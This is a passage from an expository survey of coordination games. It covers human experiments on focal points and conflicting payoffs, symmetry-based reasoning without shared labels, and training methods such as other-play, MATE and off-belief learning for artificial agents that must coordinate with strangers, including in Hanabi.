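People sometimes reason this way under conflict. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden gave players three options without salient labels. Matching on the first paid 10 and 9, on the second 9 and 10, and on the third 9 and 8. Only the third option had no mirror image, so a pair could have used it to match for certain, but just 5.6 per cent of players chose it. When the third option paid 9 and 9 instead, 69 per cent chose it. The level-k model predicts that nobody above level 0 will choose it in this second game. Players seem to have accepted a small loss to make sure of matching when the solution treated them equally.

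### Dividing discs instead of naming letters

Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui introduced a game called the bargaining table in 2013 to study cues that, unlike the labels X and Y, suggest who should get more. Each player has a base at the edge of a nine-by-nine grid with discs worth money lying on it. Without communicating, each player claims one or more discs. If they claim different discs, each keeps what they claimed, but if they both claim the same disc, neither gets anything.

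In one version with two discs, a disc lies near each base, which suggests that each player should take the nearer one. In the other version, each disc is equally far from both bases. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports the share of the available money that players could expect to earn.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Both discs equally far | Gain from nearness, in points |
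|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% | 37.7 |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 16.2 |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 5.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 |

With discs worth 6 and 5, more than three quarters of players on each side claimed the disc near them, so most players near the less valuable disc settled for it. Nearness therefore helped when one player got 20 per cent more than the other, while the letter X had failed at a difference of 2 per cent. But the benefit shrank quickly as the values diverged, and the gain in the last row was not statistically significant.

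When the discs are unequal, the players want different outcomes and one of them ends up with less. A later experiment separated these effects with a story about a couple who have agreed to meet for pizza but not at which of two places. The wife enjoys pizza more than her husband does, so she gains more wherever they meet, but neither prefers one place to the other.

Players coordinated better in this game than in the usual battle of the sexes, even when one got 17 and the other 4. They still did worse than with equal payoffs. Inequality therefore makes coordination somewhat harder, but most of the difficulty comes from the players wanting different outcomes, which gives each a reason to wonder whether the other will give way.

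### Hiding the payoffs and raising the stakes

Experiments may exaggerate this problem by showing everyone exactly what each outcome is worth to both players. People outside the laboratory seldom know so much. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, therefore hid some of the values of the discs on the bargaining table. Each disc could be worth a different amount to each player. For example, one disc might be worth £11 to a player and the other £10, while the partner's values might be the same or reversed.

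In one condition, players saw only their own values. If both players took the nearer disc, they would always agree and earn £10.50 each on average. If each took the disc they valued more, they would agree only half the time and earn £5.50 each on average. Players still found the extra pound hard to ignore, and they claimed the nearer disc even less often than when they could see that their interests conflicted.

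Level-k reasoning can explain this. A level-1 player who doesn't know which disc the partner prefers has no reason to expect the partner to claim one rather than the other, so the player takes the more valuable disc. Players at every higher level do the same.

In another condition, neither player saw any values. Nearness helped more here, but still less than in games with equal payoffs. This is harder to explain, because neither player had a value to be tempted by, and both level-k reasoning and team reasoning predict that players will take the nearer disc.

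Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran games like the X–Y experiment at the original payoffs, a tenth of those payoffs and three times those payoffs. Higher stakes made players choose the salient label more often when payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. Penczynski and colleagues split each payoff into parts so that players could see how much they gained in common from matching. This improved coordination, though conflict still reduced it.

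### Too many cues

People can also fail to coordinate when none of them would gain by choosing differently from the others. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) asked students to match a partner by choosing among two American presidents and a Chinese city, and each student in a matched pair won $5. Other students won $5 if they and a partner both picked the option that an earlier participant had called different from the rest.

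| Options | Chose the city to match | Match rate | Chose the city as the different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 47% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 33% | 92% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 34% | 80% |

The city is the odd one out in every row, and students could easily spot it when asked to. But when the presidents were famous, students trying to match each other did no better than chance. The famous names drew their attention, which left them with two or three equally good candidates.

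The X–Y game is similar. Players notice the payoffs, but these can't settle the choice because the two players' payoffs favor different letters. The label could still settle it, but only if both players ignore the payoffs, and neither can be sure that the other will.

Players may also try to compromise between two cues. In a 1992 experiment, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden dealt two players four cards each and told them that the four aces together were worth £10. Each player demanded a share, and both got nothing if the demands came to more than £10. When one player held three of the aces, an equal split and a split of £7.50 to £2.50 both seemed natural. About half of the players with three aces demanded £5, but 24 per cent demanded £6 and 12 per cent demanded £7.50. Since 48 per cent of those with one ace demanded £5, at least one in six random pairings would have left both players with nothing.

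People from different places may weigh the same cue differently. Jackson and Xing ran a three-option game with players in the United States and India. Indians were more likely than Americans to follow a hint that drew attention to an option favoring one player, while Americans responded more strongly to a hint that pointed to the equal option.

In experiments by Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, people usually matched more often when they supplied their own answer than when they chose from a list. Competition among cues may also explain this result. A list lets people compare the options and notice an odd one out, which may compete with the favourite. Most experiments on focal points use lists, so they may understate how well people match elsewhere.

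### Do people match better with someone they know?

Knowing the partner might help a player guess which cue the partner will use, but it might also bring more cues to mind. Two friends trying to name the same place could choose their shared hometown or the capital. *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant in solving pure coordination* (Gächter, Starmer and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 308 officer candidates in the Swiss Army, who had lived and trained in classes of about 25 for four weeks. Each received a booklet with a photograph of their partner, who was either a classmate or a stranger.

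In three games they had to write the same number, year or Swiss town as their partner. In the other three they had to choose the same slice of a pie with three slices, one of them white. Closeness made a clear difference in only two of the six games:

- **Naming a year.** In the first of two groups of candidates, the chance of a match was 0.43 for those paired with classmates and 0.24 for those paired with strangers. In the second group, it was about 0.38 for both.
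- **Choosing a slice when all three paid the same.** In the first group, the chance of a match was 0.40 with classmates and 0.52 with strangers. The second group showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

When matching on the white slice paid less than matching on the others, candidates in both conditions did little better than chance.

Friends may still be able to coordinate by using what they know about each other, because Gächter and colleagues compared each person's answer with those of other candidates in the same condition, not with their actual partner's. Two friends who both wrote their home town would have counted as poor coordinators if nobody else had written it. The experiment shows that closeness does not reliably draw a whole group towards one answer. Gächter and colleagues want the findings replicated before anyone generalises from them.

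### How much do labels help under conflict?

Conflict between players' interests can reduce coordination, but a more conspicuous label can restore some of it. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) gave 210 people pies with one red slice and between one and ten white ones. In the games with conflict, one white slice swapped the two players' payoffs from the red slice, and any other white slices paid the same as the red one. Adding white slices made the red one stand out more without changing what it paid.

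| Payoffs on the red slice | Match rate, 2 slices | Match rate, 11 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 (no conflict) | 58% | 85% |
| 10.10 and 10 | 50% | 61% |
| 11 and 10 | 50% | 58% |
| 13 and 8 | 49% | 57% |
| 15 and 6 | 49% | 57% |

When the players' interests conflicted, the extra salience raised the match rate by 8 to 11 percentage points, compared with 27 when the payoffs were equal. The improvement persisted even when one player got two and a half times as much as the other. But with eleven slices, players still failed to match about four times in ten.

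A stronger label can also make players match less often. In another game, one white slice paid both players 11 and every other slice paid them 10. With two slices, nearly everyone chose the one that paid 11, and the match rate was 93 per cent. With eleven slices, 27 per cent of choices went to the red slice, which paid 10, and the match rate fell to 59 per cent.

The same researchers then had 98 other people play with all four sizes of pie. In the games with conflict, these players chose the red slice of the two-slice pie 66 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 54 per cent for people who saw only that pie. The players who saw all four sizes received no feedback until the end, so they can't have learned to choose red by seeing it succeed. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that people recognised the red slice as a solution in the larger pies, where it was obvious, and then applied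 the idea to the smaller ones.

Labels attached to the players may work better still. Isoni and colleagues' review describes a battle of the sexes game that Cooper and coauthors ran in 1993, where each player got 600 points at their favourite equilibrium and 200 at the other. With no cue, players reached the first player's favourite 19 per cent of the time. When the first player chose first, they reached it 62 per cent of the time, even though the second player could not see the choice. The order of moves distinguished the two players in a way that both knew.

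This kind of label works only when the players differ. When Holm told Swedish students their partner's gender, both men and women chose their own favourite option more often if the partner was a woman. This helped a man and a woman coordinate, but made two women less likely to.

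## What can players do when the options carry no shared labels?

A label helps only if both players can read it. Suppose two robots from different firms face the same row of ten levers. One robot's software numbers the levers from left to right, and the other's numbers them in the order its camera detected them. If the first robot settles on lever 3, its partner can't tell which lever that is. The robots still share the structure of the game, meaning the payoff for each combination of choices, and sometimes that is enough for them to coordinate.

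### Equivalent options and the 1/*m* limit

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the plain dinner game, swapping the names of the two restaurants leaves the payoff table the same. In a game with several steps, a symmetry can also relabel the situations and what the players observe. Hu and colleagues describe a robot on a grid with its goal in the middle. Mirroring the grid from left to right doesn't change the robot's task, as long as its left and right commands are swapped too.

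Two options are equivalent if some symmetry turns one into the other. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose from *m* equivalent options, and matching on any of them has a payoff of 1. Without shared labels, Ana's list of the options is a random shuffle of Ben's. The option she takes is equally likely to be any of the *m* options on his list, so they match with probability 1/*m*, which is half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten. No method of choosing, such as taking the nearest option, can raise or lower that chance.

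Theorists model this limit by requiring players to give equivalent options equal probability. Two such players both choose any particular option with probability 1/*m*², so with *m* options the probability that they match is again 1/*m*. In *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) trace the requirement to Haller and Crawford, who derived it from the assumption that players have no common language for describing the game.

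### Finding the option with no twin

In the lever game, the nine levers that pay 1 are equivalent to each other. No symmetry turns the 0.9 lever into one of them, because that would change the payoffs, so both players can single it out. Suppose each player pulls one of the nine with total probability *x*, spread evenly, and the odd lever with probability 1 − *x*. Their expected payoff is

*x*²/9 + 0.9(1 − *x*)².

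This curve is shaped like a bowl, so its highest point is at one of the ends. The players get 1/9 at *x* = 1 and 0.9 at *x* = 0, so they should both pull the odd lever. This would be true as long as the odd lever paid more than 1/9.

A player also needs only a little confidence that the partner will pull the odd lever to make pulling it worthwhile. If the partner pulls the odd lever with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the nine ordinary levers at random, the expected payoff is 0.9*q* from the odd lever and (1 − *q*)/9 from an ordinary one. The odd lever is better once *q* is above 0.11. If matching on the odd lever were worth only 0.12, it would still be the best choice for the pair, but a player would have to be 48 per cent sure that the partner would pull it.

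The three-action game works the same way. Swapping actions 1 and 2 for both players leaves the table unchanged, so those actions are equivalent, while action 3 has no counterpart. Let each player take action 1 or 2 with total probability *x*. When both do, they are equally likely to match and get 2 or mismatch and lose 2, for an average of 0. In every other case they get 1. The expected payoff is therefore 1 − *x*², which is highest when both players always take action 3. The worst-case rules also choose action 3, although they give no reason to pull the odd lever.

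Goranko and colleagues state a general principle for games in which both players win or both lose. A player should avoid any choice that can win only if the players happen to pick the right members of their sets of equivalent options. One of their examples looks like this as a table:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

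A row player who thinks all five columns are equally likely will avoid R1, which wins one time in five, and choose R2 or R3, which win two times in five. But R2 and R3 are equivalent, and so are the last four columns, so players who aim for that part of the table win only half the time. R1 and C1 have no equivalents, so if both players look for the unique option, they always win.

Players may also be interchangeable with each other, which creates a different trap.

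| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

R2 is the only row that wins against two columns, and C4 is the only column that wins against two rows. Both are easy to pick out, but they lose against each other. If the players exchanged roles, R2 would become C4, so any reason for the row player to choose R2 is also a reason for the column player to choose C4. Goranko and colleagues therefore add a principle that rules out such choices too. It leads the players to R1 and C1, which correspond to each other and win.

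### Other-play

Hu and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a training method for artificial agents, called other-play. A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does after anything it might have observed. Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows policy π₂. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest *J*, so two agents that train together can settle on any of the nine levers. Other-play looks for the pair with the highest value of

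the average, over all symmetries φ, of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Here φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after a relabelling, and every symmetry has the same weight. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent and uses it to relabel the game that agent sees. One agent's "lever 3" is usually a different lever from its partner's, so learning to pull "lever 3" doesn't reliably produce a match. The odd lever is the only one both agents can identify in every episode.

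Hu and colleagues tested both methods on the lever game. Self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs. Other-play agents earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner. Self-play agents would never choose the odd lever, since a pair that trains together can always do better.

The argument that designers should adopt other-play has five steps:

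1. If both policies go through the same relabelling, the score stays the same, because the game is the same.
2. Combining one fixed symmetry with each symmetry in the set produces the whole set again.
3. It follows that relabelling only the partner gives the same average score as relabelling the two players independently.
4. Players without shared labels are already in that position. Whatever rule they use, chance shuffles the labels between them, so they can't beat the highest other-play score.
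5. Other-play finds the policies that achieve this score. Since the players share their payoff, a designer who switched to another rule alone could not gain by it.

Hu and colleagues call the result a meta-equilibrium because it is an equilibrium among learning rules rather than actions. They conclude it is the best one available.

### What the argument takes for granted

The odd lever is worth 0.9 only if the partner pulls it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare other-play with training an agent to respond to a population of self-play agents. Those partners each pull one of the nine ordinary levers, so the best response is to choose among the nine at random and earn 1/9. An other-play agent would earn nothing with them. Other-play therefore suits designers who expect each other to use it, but not an agent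 entering a population with different habits.

The designer must also know the game's symmetries. These are obvious in a row of levers, but Treutlein and colleagues note that finding them in general is as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines are identical except for the names of their points.

Some symmetries are also easy to miss. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained agents on OvercookedV2, a cooking game in which one of two cooks sees the recipe and the other has to infer it. They applied other-play by shuffling the ingredients' names, but agents with the usual view of the kitchen still formed conventions around fixed positions. When they centred each agent's view on the agent itself, other-play agents scored about 117 with partners they had not trained with, compared with 47 in an earlier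 study that used the usual view. The two studies differ in other ways, but Benintendi and colleagues attribute the gain to the change of view.

If the players share labels, other-play ignores useful information. Ana and Ben would still meet only half the time, even if one restaurant were famous and almost everyone would go there. Labels can also lead people away from an option that other-play would choose, as when Gneezy and Rottenstreich's students overlooked the one city in a list that also named two famous presidents. An agent that looks only for the odd one out would not have matched the students reliably.

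The last step of the argument also requires the players to receive the same payoff. Suppose Ana prefers Luigi's and Ben prefers Fabio's, with the same payoffs of 2 and 1 as before. The game is unchanged if we swap both the two people and the two restaurants, so a common rule must send each player to their own favourite with the same probability *f*. They then meet at each restaurant with probability *f*(1 − *f*), and each expects 3*f*(1 − *f*). This is highest when both toss a coin, which gives each 0.75. But if Ben tosses a coin, Ana can raise her own payoff to 1 by always going to Luigi's. The best common rule is therefore no longer stable, and the stable one is the game's random equilibrium, which gives both a lower payoff.

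### When two best policies tie

Hu and colleagues' argument also assumes, without saying so, that only one policy achieves the highest other-play score. A small game shows what can go wrong. The players share the following payoffs:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are not equivalent, because A earns something when the partner takes C and B does not. Any relabelling of the options would change this table, so other-play has no labels to shuffle and works just like self-play. The payoff is 1 if both players take A or both take B. If half of all training runs produce players who take A and half produce players who take B, two players from separate runs average 0.5.

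A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to take any action could break the tie by choosing A, which averages 0.5 compared with 0.33 for B. But C is never better than A and sometimes worse, so a player who starts by discarding dominated actions removes C. A and B are then equivalent, because only C distinguished them. Discarding dominated actions is usually sensible, but here two players who do it can no longer coordinate reliably.

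Treutlein and colleagues found the problem in a lever game with two rounds. In each round, two players pull one of two levers and get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. After the first round, they see each other's choices. They can only guess in the first round, and if they miss, they have to guess again. If they match, they have two ways to match again:

- both repeat their first choice;
- both switch to the other lever.

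Each method gives an expected total of 0.5. The first round averages 0, and the second adds 1 in the half of games where the players matched in the first round and averages 0 in the rest. Shuffling the names of the levers does not help the players choose between the methods, because a player who repeats is still repeating after the names change. If one player repeats and the other switches after a match, they are certain to fail in the second round, and the expected total falls to −0.5.

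In 320 training runs, other-play produced the two policies almost equally often, 51 per cent to 49. Agents from different runs averaged −0.03 when paired, although nearly all had learned a policy close to the best possible under other-play's objective.

With ten levers instead of two, repeating and switching are no longer tied. After a match, both players can repeat, but they can't reliably switch to the same lever because there are nine others. Treutlein and colleagues use this version to criticise Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, which allows a separate relabelling of the levers in each round. The players then can't identify the lever they both pulled last time, so they must guess again. The theory can't solve the ten-lever game because it includes too many symmetries. Other-play has the opposite problem in the two-lever game, which it can't settle because it includes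 too few.

### Breaking the tie

Treutlein and colleagues formalize this problem as a label-free coordination game. Each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the same task and trains a team of agents on it. Each then keeps one agent from their team, and these agents play the original task together. The designers want a learning method that does well when they all use it.

Treutlein and colleagues propose other-play with tie-breaking. A designer trains several policies with other-play, ranks them with a fixed scoring function, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If every designer uses the same function and trains enough policies, they will all keep compatible ones. Treutlein and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method is the best solution to the label-free problem, and that no designer gains by switching to another method while the others keep using it.

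The scoring function must not depend on labels, so it rewrites each record of play with the first lever to appear as 0 and a different lever as 1. A player's two pulls become 0, 0 if it repeated a lever and 0, 1 if it switched, whatever the levers were called. A neural network with random but fixed weights then turns these records into numbers.

Treutlein and colleagues tested the method on the two-round game and on a three-round game. In the three-round game, the players try to match on one of two levers in the first two rounds, and player 1 alone has an additional task in the last round. The table shows how agents from separate runs scored when they played together.

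| Policies trained by each designer | Two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain other-play) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| Best possible | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Although the method works, Treutlein and colleagues conclude that it defeats its own purpose, because it assumes that designers who can't agree on a lever can agree on the weights of a random network, which are just as arbitrary. They tried 20 such networks on the two-round game. Only 4 led both players to repeat a successful choice, and the other 16 led them to switch, which few human partners would expect.

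In the three-round game, player 1's additional task makes the players distinguishable, so after a mismatch one can stay while the other moves. The choice of who moves is arbitrary, and it differed between training runs. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to guess again. That policy would average 1.5, less than the best possible score but much more than the 0.90 that plain other-play scored between strangers. Neither version of other-play will learn it, because both maximize the score on the assumption that everyone breaks ties alike.

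They propose instead that designers should be able to share general ideas about how to train an agent but no code, parameters or random seeds. A shared preference for simple policies would count as a general idea and could justify repeating a success. They admit they can't draw a precise line between an idea and an implementation detail. Researchers commonly pair agents from training runs that differ only in their random seeds, which is a much easier test than pairing agents whose designers shared only general ideas. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well such methods work when implementations differ.

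### Using a mismatch

Players who meet more than once can use their own history in place of labels. Even a failed attempt helps if it makes some option different from the rest. The simplest case is a game in which two players can see each other's earlier choices and keep choosing until they match.

With two options, a mismatch doesn't help the players coordinate in the next round. If both repeat their choices or both switch, they mismatch again. Nothing distinguishes the players, so no rule can make one repeat and the other switch. People who meet on a pavement and keep stepping to the same side have this problem. The best they can do is choose at random each time, which takes two rounds on average to produce a match.

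With three options, a first-round mismatch leaves one that neither player has tried. In Haller and Crawford's strategy, both players choose that option in the second round, so they always match by then. They match in the first round a third of the time, so coordination takes an average of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2, or about 1.67 rounds. Adding a third option therefore speeds up coordination, even though it makes an immediate match less likely.

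Kuusisto and Rönnholm worked out the best method for every number of options. With five, the players should again avoid anything they have already tried. A first mismatch leaves three untried options and a second leaves one, so they match by the third round. With six or more, they match faster on average if they ignore the untried options and each choose at random between their own first choice and their partner's, as in the two-option game.

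| Number of options | Best average number of rounds | Longest it can take with that method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No limit |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | No limit |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | No limit |
| 7 | 2.71 | No limit |
| 10 | 2.8 | No limit |

If both players keep choosing at random between the two options they picked in the first round, they match in fewer than three rounds on average, however many options there are. With *m* options, they match in the first round with probability 1/*m* and otherwise need two more rounds on average, for an overall average of 3 − 2/*m*. Two players who ignored the history and chose at random among ten levers each round would need ten rounds on average.

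The method that is fastest on average isn't always the one that guarantees a match soonest. With seven options, players who always try new ones are sure to match within four rounds but take three on average, compared with 2.71 for the faster method. With an even number of options, no method guarantees a match, because the players may use up the options in pairs, leaving no single option for both to choose. Kuusisto and Rönnholm also warn that two computers with the same random number generator could move in step forever without matching.

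For every number of options except four, only one method gives the best average. Kuusisto and Rönnholm argue that rational players should adopt this method because no other method ties with it. With four options, infinitely many methods tie, so players would first have to coordinate on a method.

Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, are more doubtful about what rationality alone can achieve. Kuusisto and Rönnholm's game stops at the first match, but most people who coordinate once have to do it again. After a match in a two-option game, the players can keep coordinating by repeating their choices or by alternating between the options. Both methods are equally good, so a player who knows only that its partner is rational can't tell which one the partner will use. Treutlein and colleagues later found this tie in trained agents. The tie does not arise with three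 options, because a player who wanted to switch would have two others to choose from, so repeating is the only method that both players can follow.

Players may also disagree about what counts as repeating a choice, as Ana and Ben could after yesterday's dropped call. Goyal and Janssen imagine a player who uses "tottom" to mean the top option until a certain date and the bottom option after it. When the player switches from top to bottom after that date, it believes it is repeating "tottom", but its partner sees a change.

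People do not always find the best method, even when there is only one. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports evidence that people learn optimally when the task makes few mental demands and gives them little information. Irrelevant information or a more complex task can prevent them from doing so. An agent playing with people should therefore not assume that they will choose the unused option just because it is the best reply to a mismatch.

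Early choices can be useful because they affect later ones. Haller and Crawford analyse games in which players sometimes take a dominated action in the first rounds, hoping to set a precedent that helps them later. Agents trained with other-play can learn similar behavior in a game with several rounds, but it has no benefit in a single-round game.

### Watching the partner's attention

Benintendi and colleagues let agents exchange information before they choose. In their Card Alignment Game, two agents must pick the same one of five cards. They can point at cards for seven steps, and then each chooses privately. They earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Randomly shuffling the cards' colours and positions during training stops the agents from settling on a rule such as "always take the red one". All five cards are equivalent, so without further information the agents can match only a fifth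 of the time.

People would solve this by looking at the card they meant to take and following each other's gaze. The researchers' method, called MATE, gives agents a similar ability. The network that processes an agent's view produces an attention map, which records how much weight it gives to each part of the image. MATE adds three things to the training:

1. Each agent sees its partner's attention map from the previous step, rearranged to fit its own view of the cards.
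2. An extra training signal rewards the agent for attending to the objects that the partner will attend to next.
3. Other-play's random relabelling prevents the agents from using colour or position as a private code.

Over 48 training runs, MATE agents scored 0.872 with their training partners and 0.823 with agents from other runs. Self-play agents solved the game with their training partners but did no better than chance with agents from other runs. Other-play agents stayed at chance with both. The attention maps of MATE agents gradually converged on one card, which both players then chose.

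All three additions were necessary. Without the relabelling, agents scored perfectly with their training partners and at chance with strangers, so they must have found a private code. Without the partner's attention map, they did no better than other-play. Agents that saw the map but did not get the extra training signal also stayed at chance.

The other-play agents could not see where their partners were pointing, so they had nothing to coordinate on and could not have scored above one fifth. MATE's agents did better because they had extra information and were trained to use it, so the gap in scores is not strong evidence against other-play. Kuusisto and Rönnholm's result implies that two players who could see clearly which of five cards the other pointed at would be certain to agree within three steps. The game allows seven, so they could score 1 without any shared labels, which leaves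 room for improvement on MATE's 0.823.

Benintendi and colleagues also tested MATE on two more complex games, the cooking game described above and a foraging game. The foraging game has eight apples on a grid and lasts at most 50 steps, and two agents must reach the same apple and pick it up together.

| Game | Self-play, training partner | Self-play, stranger | MATE, training partner | MATE, stranger |
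|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Cooking | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

The foraging result is the clearer of the two. Several apples are often equally good targets, and agents that fail to agree on one run out of time. MATE agents did almost as well with strangers as with partners they had trained with, and they outperformed self-play agents that had trained together.

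In the cooking game, the agents' views overlapped for about 262 of the 400 steps, so they could follow each other's attention only part of the time. With unfamiliar partners, MATE scored 132 and other-play scored 117. But a method that encourages agents to keep their choices random during training scored 125, with a standard error of 14, so its difference from MATE may be due to chance.

MATE needs a detector that identifies the relevant objects during training. Its agents also had the same network design and differed only in random seed, which made their attention maps easy to exchange. A robot from another firm might not produce such a map or share it. Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners, so they do not know whether a person could read an agent's attention well enough to follow it, or whether an agent could follow a person's.

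## How well do trained agents play with strangers if they learn no private conventions?

In the lever game, each player acts once and has nothing to interpret. In longer games, players see some of each other's actions and can read meaning into them. Two agents that train together can settle on any meanings that work for them, but a stranger won't know those meanings. Researchers have looked for training methods that produce actions a separately trained partner can understand, and have tested these methods mostly on the card game Hanabi.

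### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for artificial intelligence. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in every colour, from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn, a player does one of three things:

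- give a hint, which means choosing a colour or a number and pointing out every card in a partner's hand that has it, at the cost of one of the team's eight tokens;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which succeeds if the card comes next in its colour's stack and otherwise costs the team one of its three lives.

The team scores a point for every card in the stacks, up to 25, or nothing at all if it loses all three lives.

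Hints are too scarce to identify every card. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, while the 25 cards it needs have 50 colours and numbers in total. One hint can cover several cards, but good players also infer more from a partner's choice of hint. Suppose Ana's first move is to tell Ben that one of his cards is green. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so based on colour alone, the card has a 30 per cent chance of being playable. But Ana had little reason to spend a token on a card Ben couldn't use, so he may play it.

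Bard and colleagues note that beginners reason like this in their first game. Experienced players take this reasoning further with a move called the finesse. Ana tells a third player, Carl, that he holds a 2, and Carl is likely to assume that he can play it. Ben can see that it is the red 2 and that nobody has played the red 1. He assumes that Ana would not invite a mistake, concludes that he must hold the red 1 himself, and plays it before Carl's turn, so Ana gets two cards played with one token.

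All this depends on the partner drawing the intended conclusion. In their 2020 experiments with other-play, Hu and colleagues found that one agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while another agent trained by the same method read it as "play your second card".

### The first attempts to remove private codes

Those experiments showed how badly self-play agents could do with strangers. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents, three for each of four network designs, with a self-play method that was then among the best for Hanabi. They also trained agents with other-play, which in Hanabi shuffles the five colours.

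| Training method | Score with its own partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Under other-play, an agent can't learn that "blue" means "discard", because its partner's blue may be any colour. Card prediction is an additional training task in which the agent predicts whether it can play or discard each of its own cards. This encourages it to act on what it knows about the cards. When Hu and colleagues used each method alone, card prediction helped more than other-play.

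Relabelling the colours doesn't remove every private convention. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule is as arbitrary as the others, but it treats all colours alike, so relabelling them doesn't change it.

### The cat-and-dog game

A much smaller game, with payoffs from Forkel and colleagues, isolates the problem. Ana and Ben share one score. Ana sees either a cat or a dog, with equal chances, and Ben can't see which. Ana can turn a light on or leave it off, with no effect on the score. She can also show Ben the animal, which loses 3 points, or end the game, which earns 1. If the game continues, Ben can name an animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline, which earns 1.

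| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Ana uses the light, and Ben reads it as she means it | 10 |
| Ana uses the light, and Ben reads it the other way round | −10 |
| Ana pays to show the animal, and Ben names it | 7 |
| Ana ends the game | 1 |

Two agents that train together soon learn a code for the light. Half of these pairs use "on" for the cat and half use it for the dog, so agents from different pairs score 0 on average. If *q* is the probability that Ben reads the light as Ana means it, using the light is worth 20*q* − 10. Showing the animal is worth 7, so the light is better only when *q* is above 0.85, and Ana should show a stranger the animal.

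A maximin player wouldn't let Ben see the cat, because he might still say "dog" and leave the team with −13, whereas ending the game guarantees 1. To get 7, Ana has to trust Ben to use what he can see, but not to know a code. A training method for meeting strangers needs to allow the first kind of trust without requiring agents to assume a shared code.

### Reading the past as random and the future as sensible

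Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, do this by treating past and future actions differently. They begin with a fixed policy, π₀, which usually acts at random, and use it to train a new policy, π₁. At every decision, the agent does the following:

1. It works out how likely each hidden situation is, as if π₀ had chosen all the actions so far.
2. It estimates what each of its own actions would earn from there if everyone followed π₁ for the rest of the game.
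3. It takes the action that earns most, knowing that its partner will in turn read that action as if π₀ had chosen it.

In the cat-and-dog game, the calculation starts with Ben, who moves last. Suppose he finds the light on. A random Ana would choose each of her four actions with probability 1/4, whichever animal she saw. The probability of a cat is therefore

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2.

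A guess is worth 0 on average, so Ben declines and collects 1. If Ana has shown him the animal, he names it and earns 10. For Ana, using the light or ending the game gives 1 and showing the animal gives 7, so she shows it.

A level-1 player in a level-k model would reach a different answer, because it expects its partner to act at random in the future as well. A level-1 Ana expects that Ben, after seeing the cat, would say "cat", say "dog" or decline with equal probability, for an average payoff of 1/3. That is less than the 3 she would give up to show him the animal, so she ends the game.

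Hu and colleagues ran each method ten times on the original version of the game, in which showing the animal reduces the score by 5. Their off-belief agents scored 5 with every partner, including those from other runs. Self-play agents scored 10 with about half of their partners and −10 with the rest. Agents trained with a cognitive hierarchy ended the game if they were at level 1, and invented conflicting codes at higher levels.

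### Grounded beliefs and a unique policy

When π₀ acts at random, the belief in the first step depends only on what the agent has observed. Hu and colleagues call it the grounded belief. If the agent has made observations *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the grounded belief in a possible history *h* is

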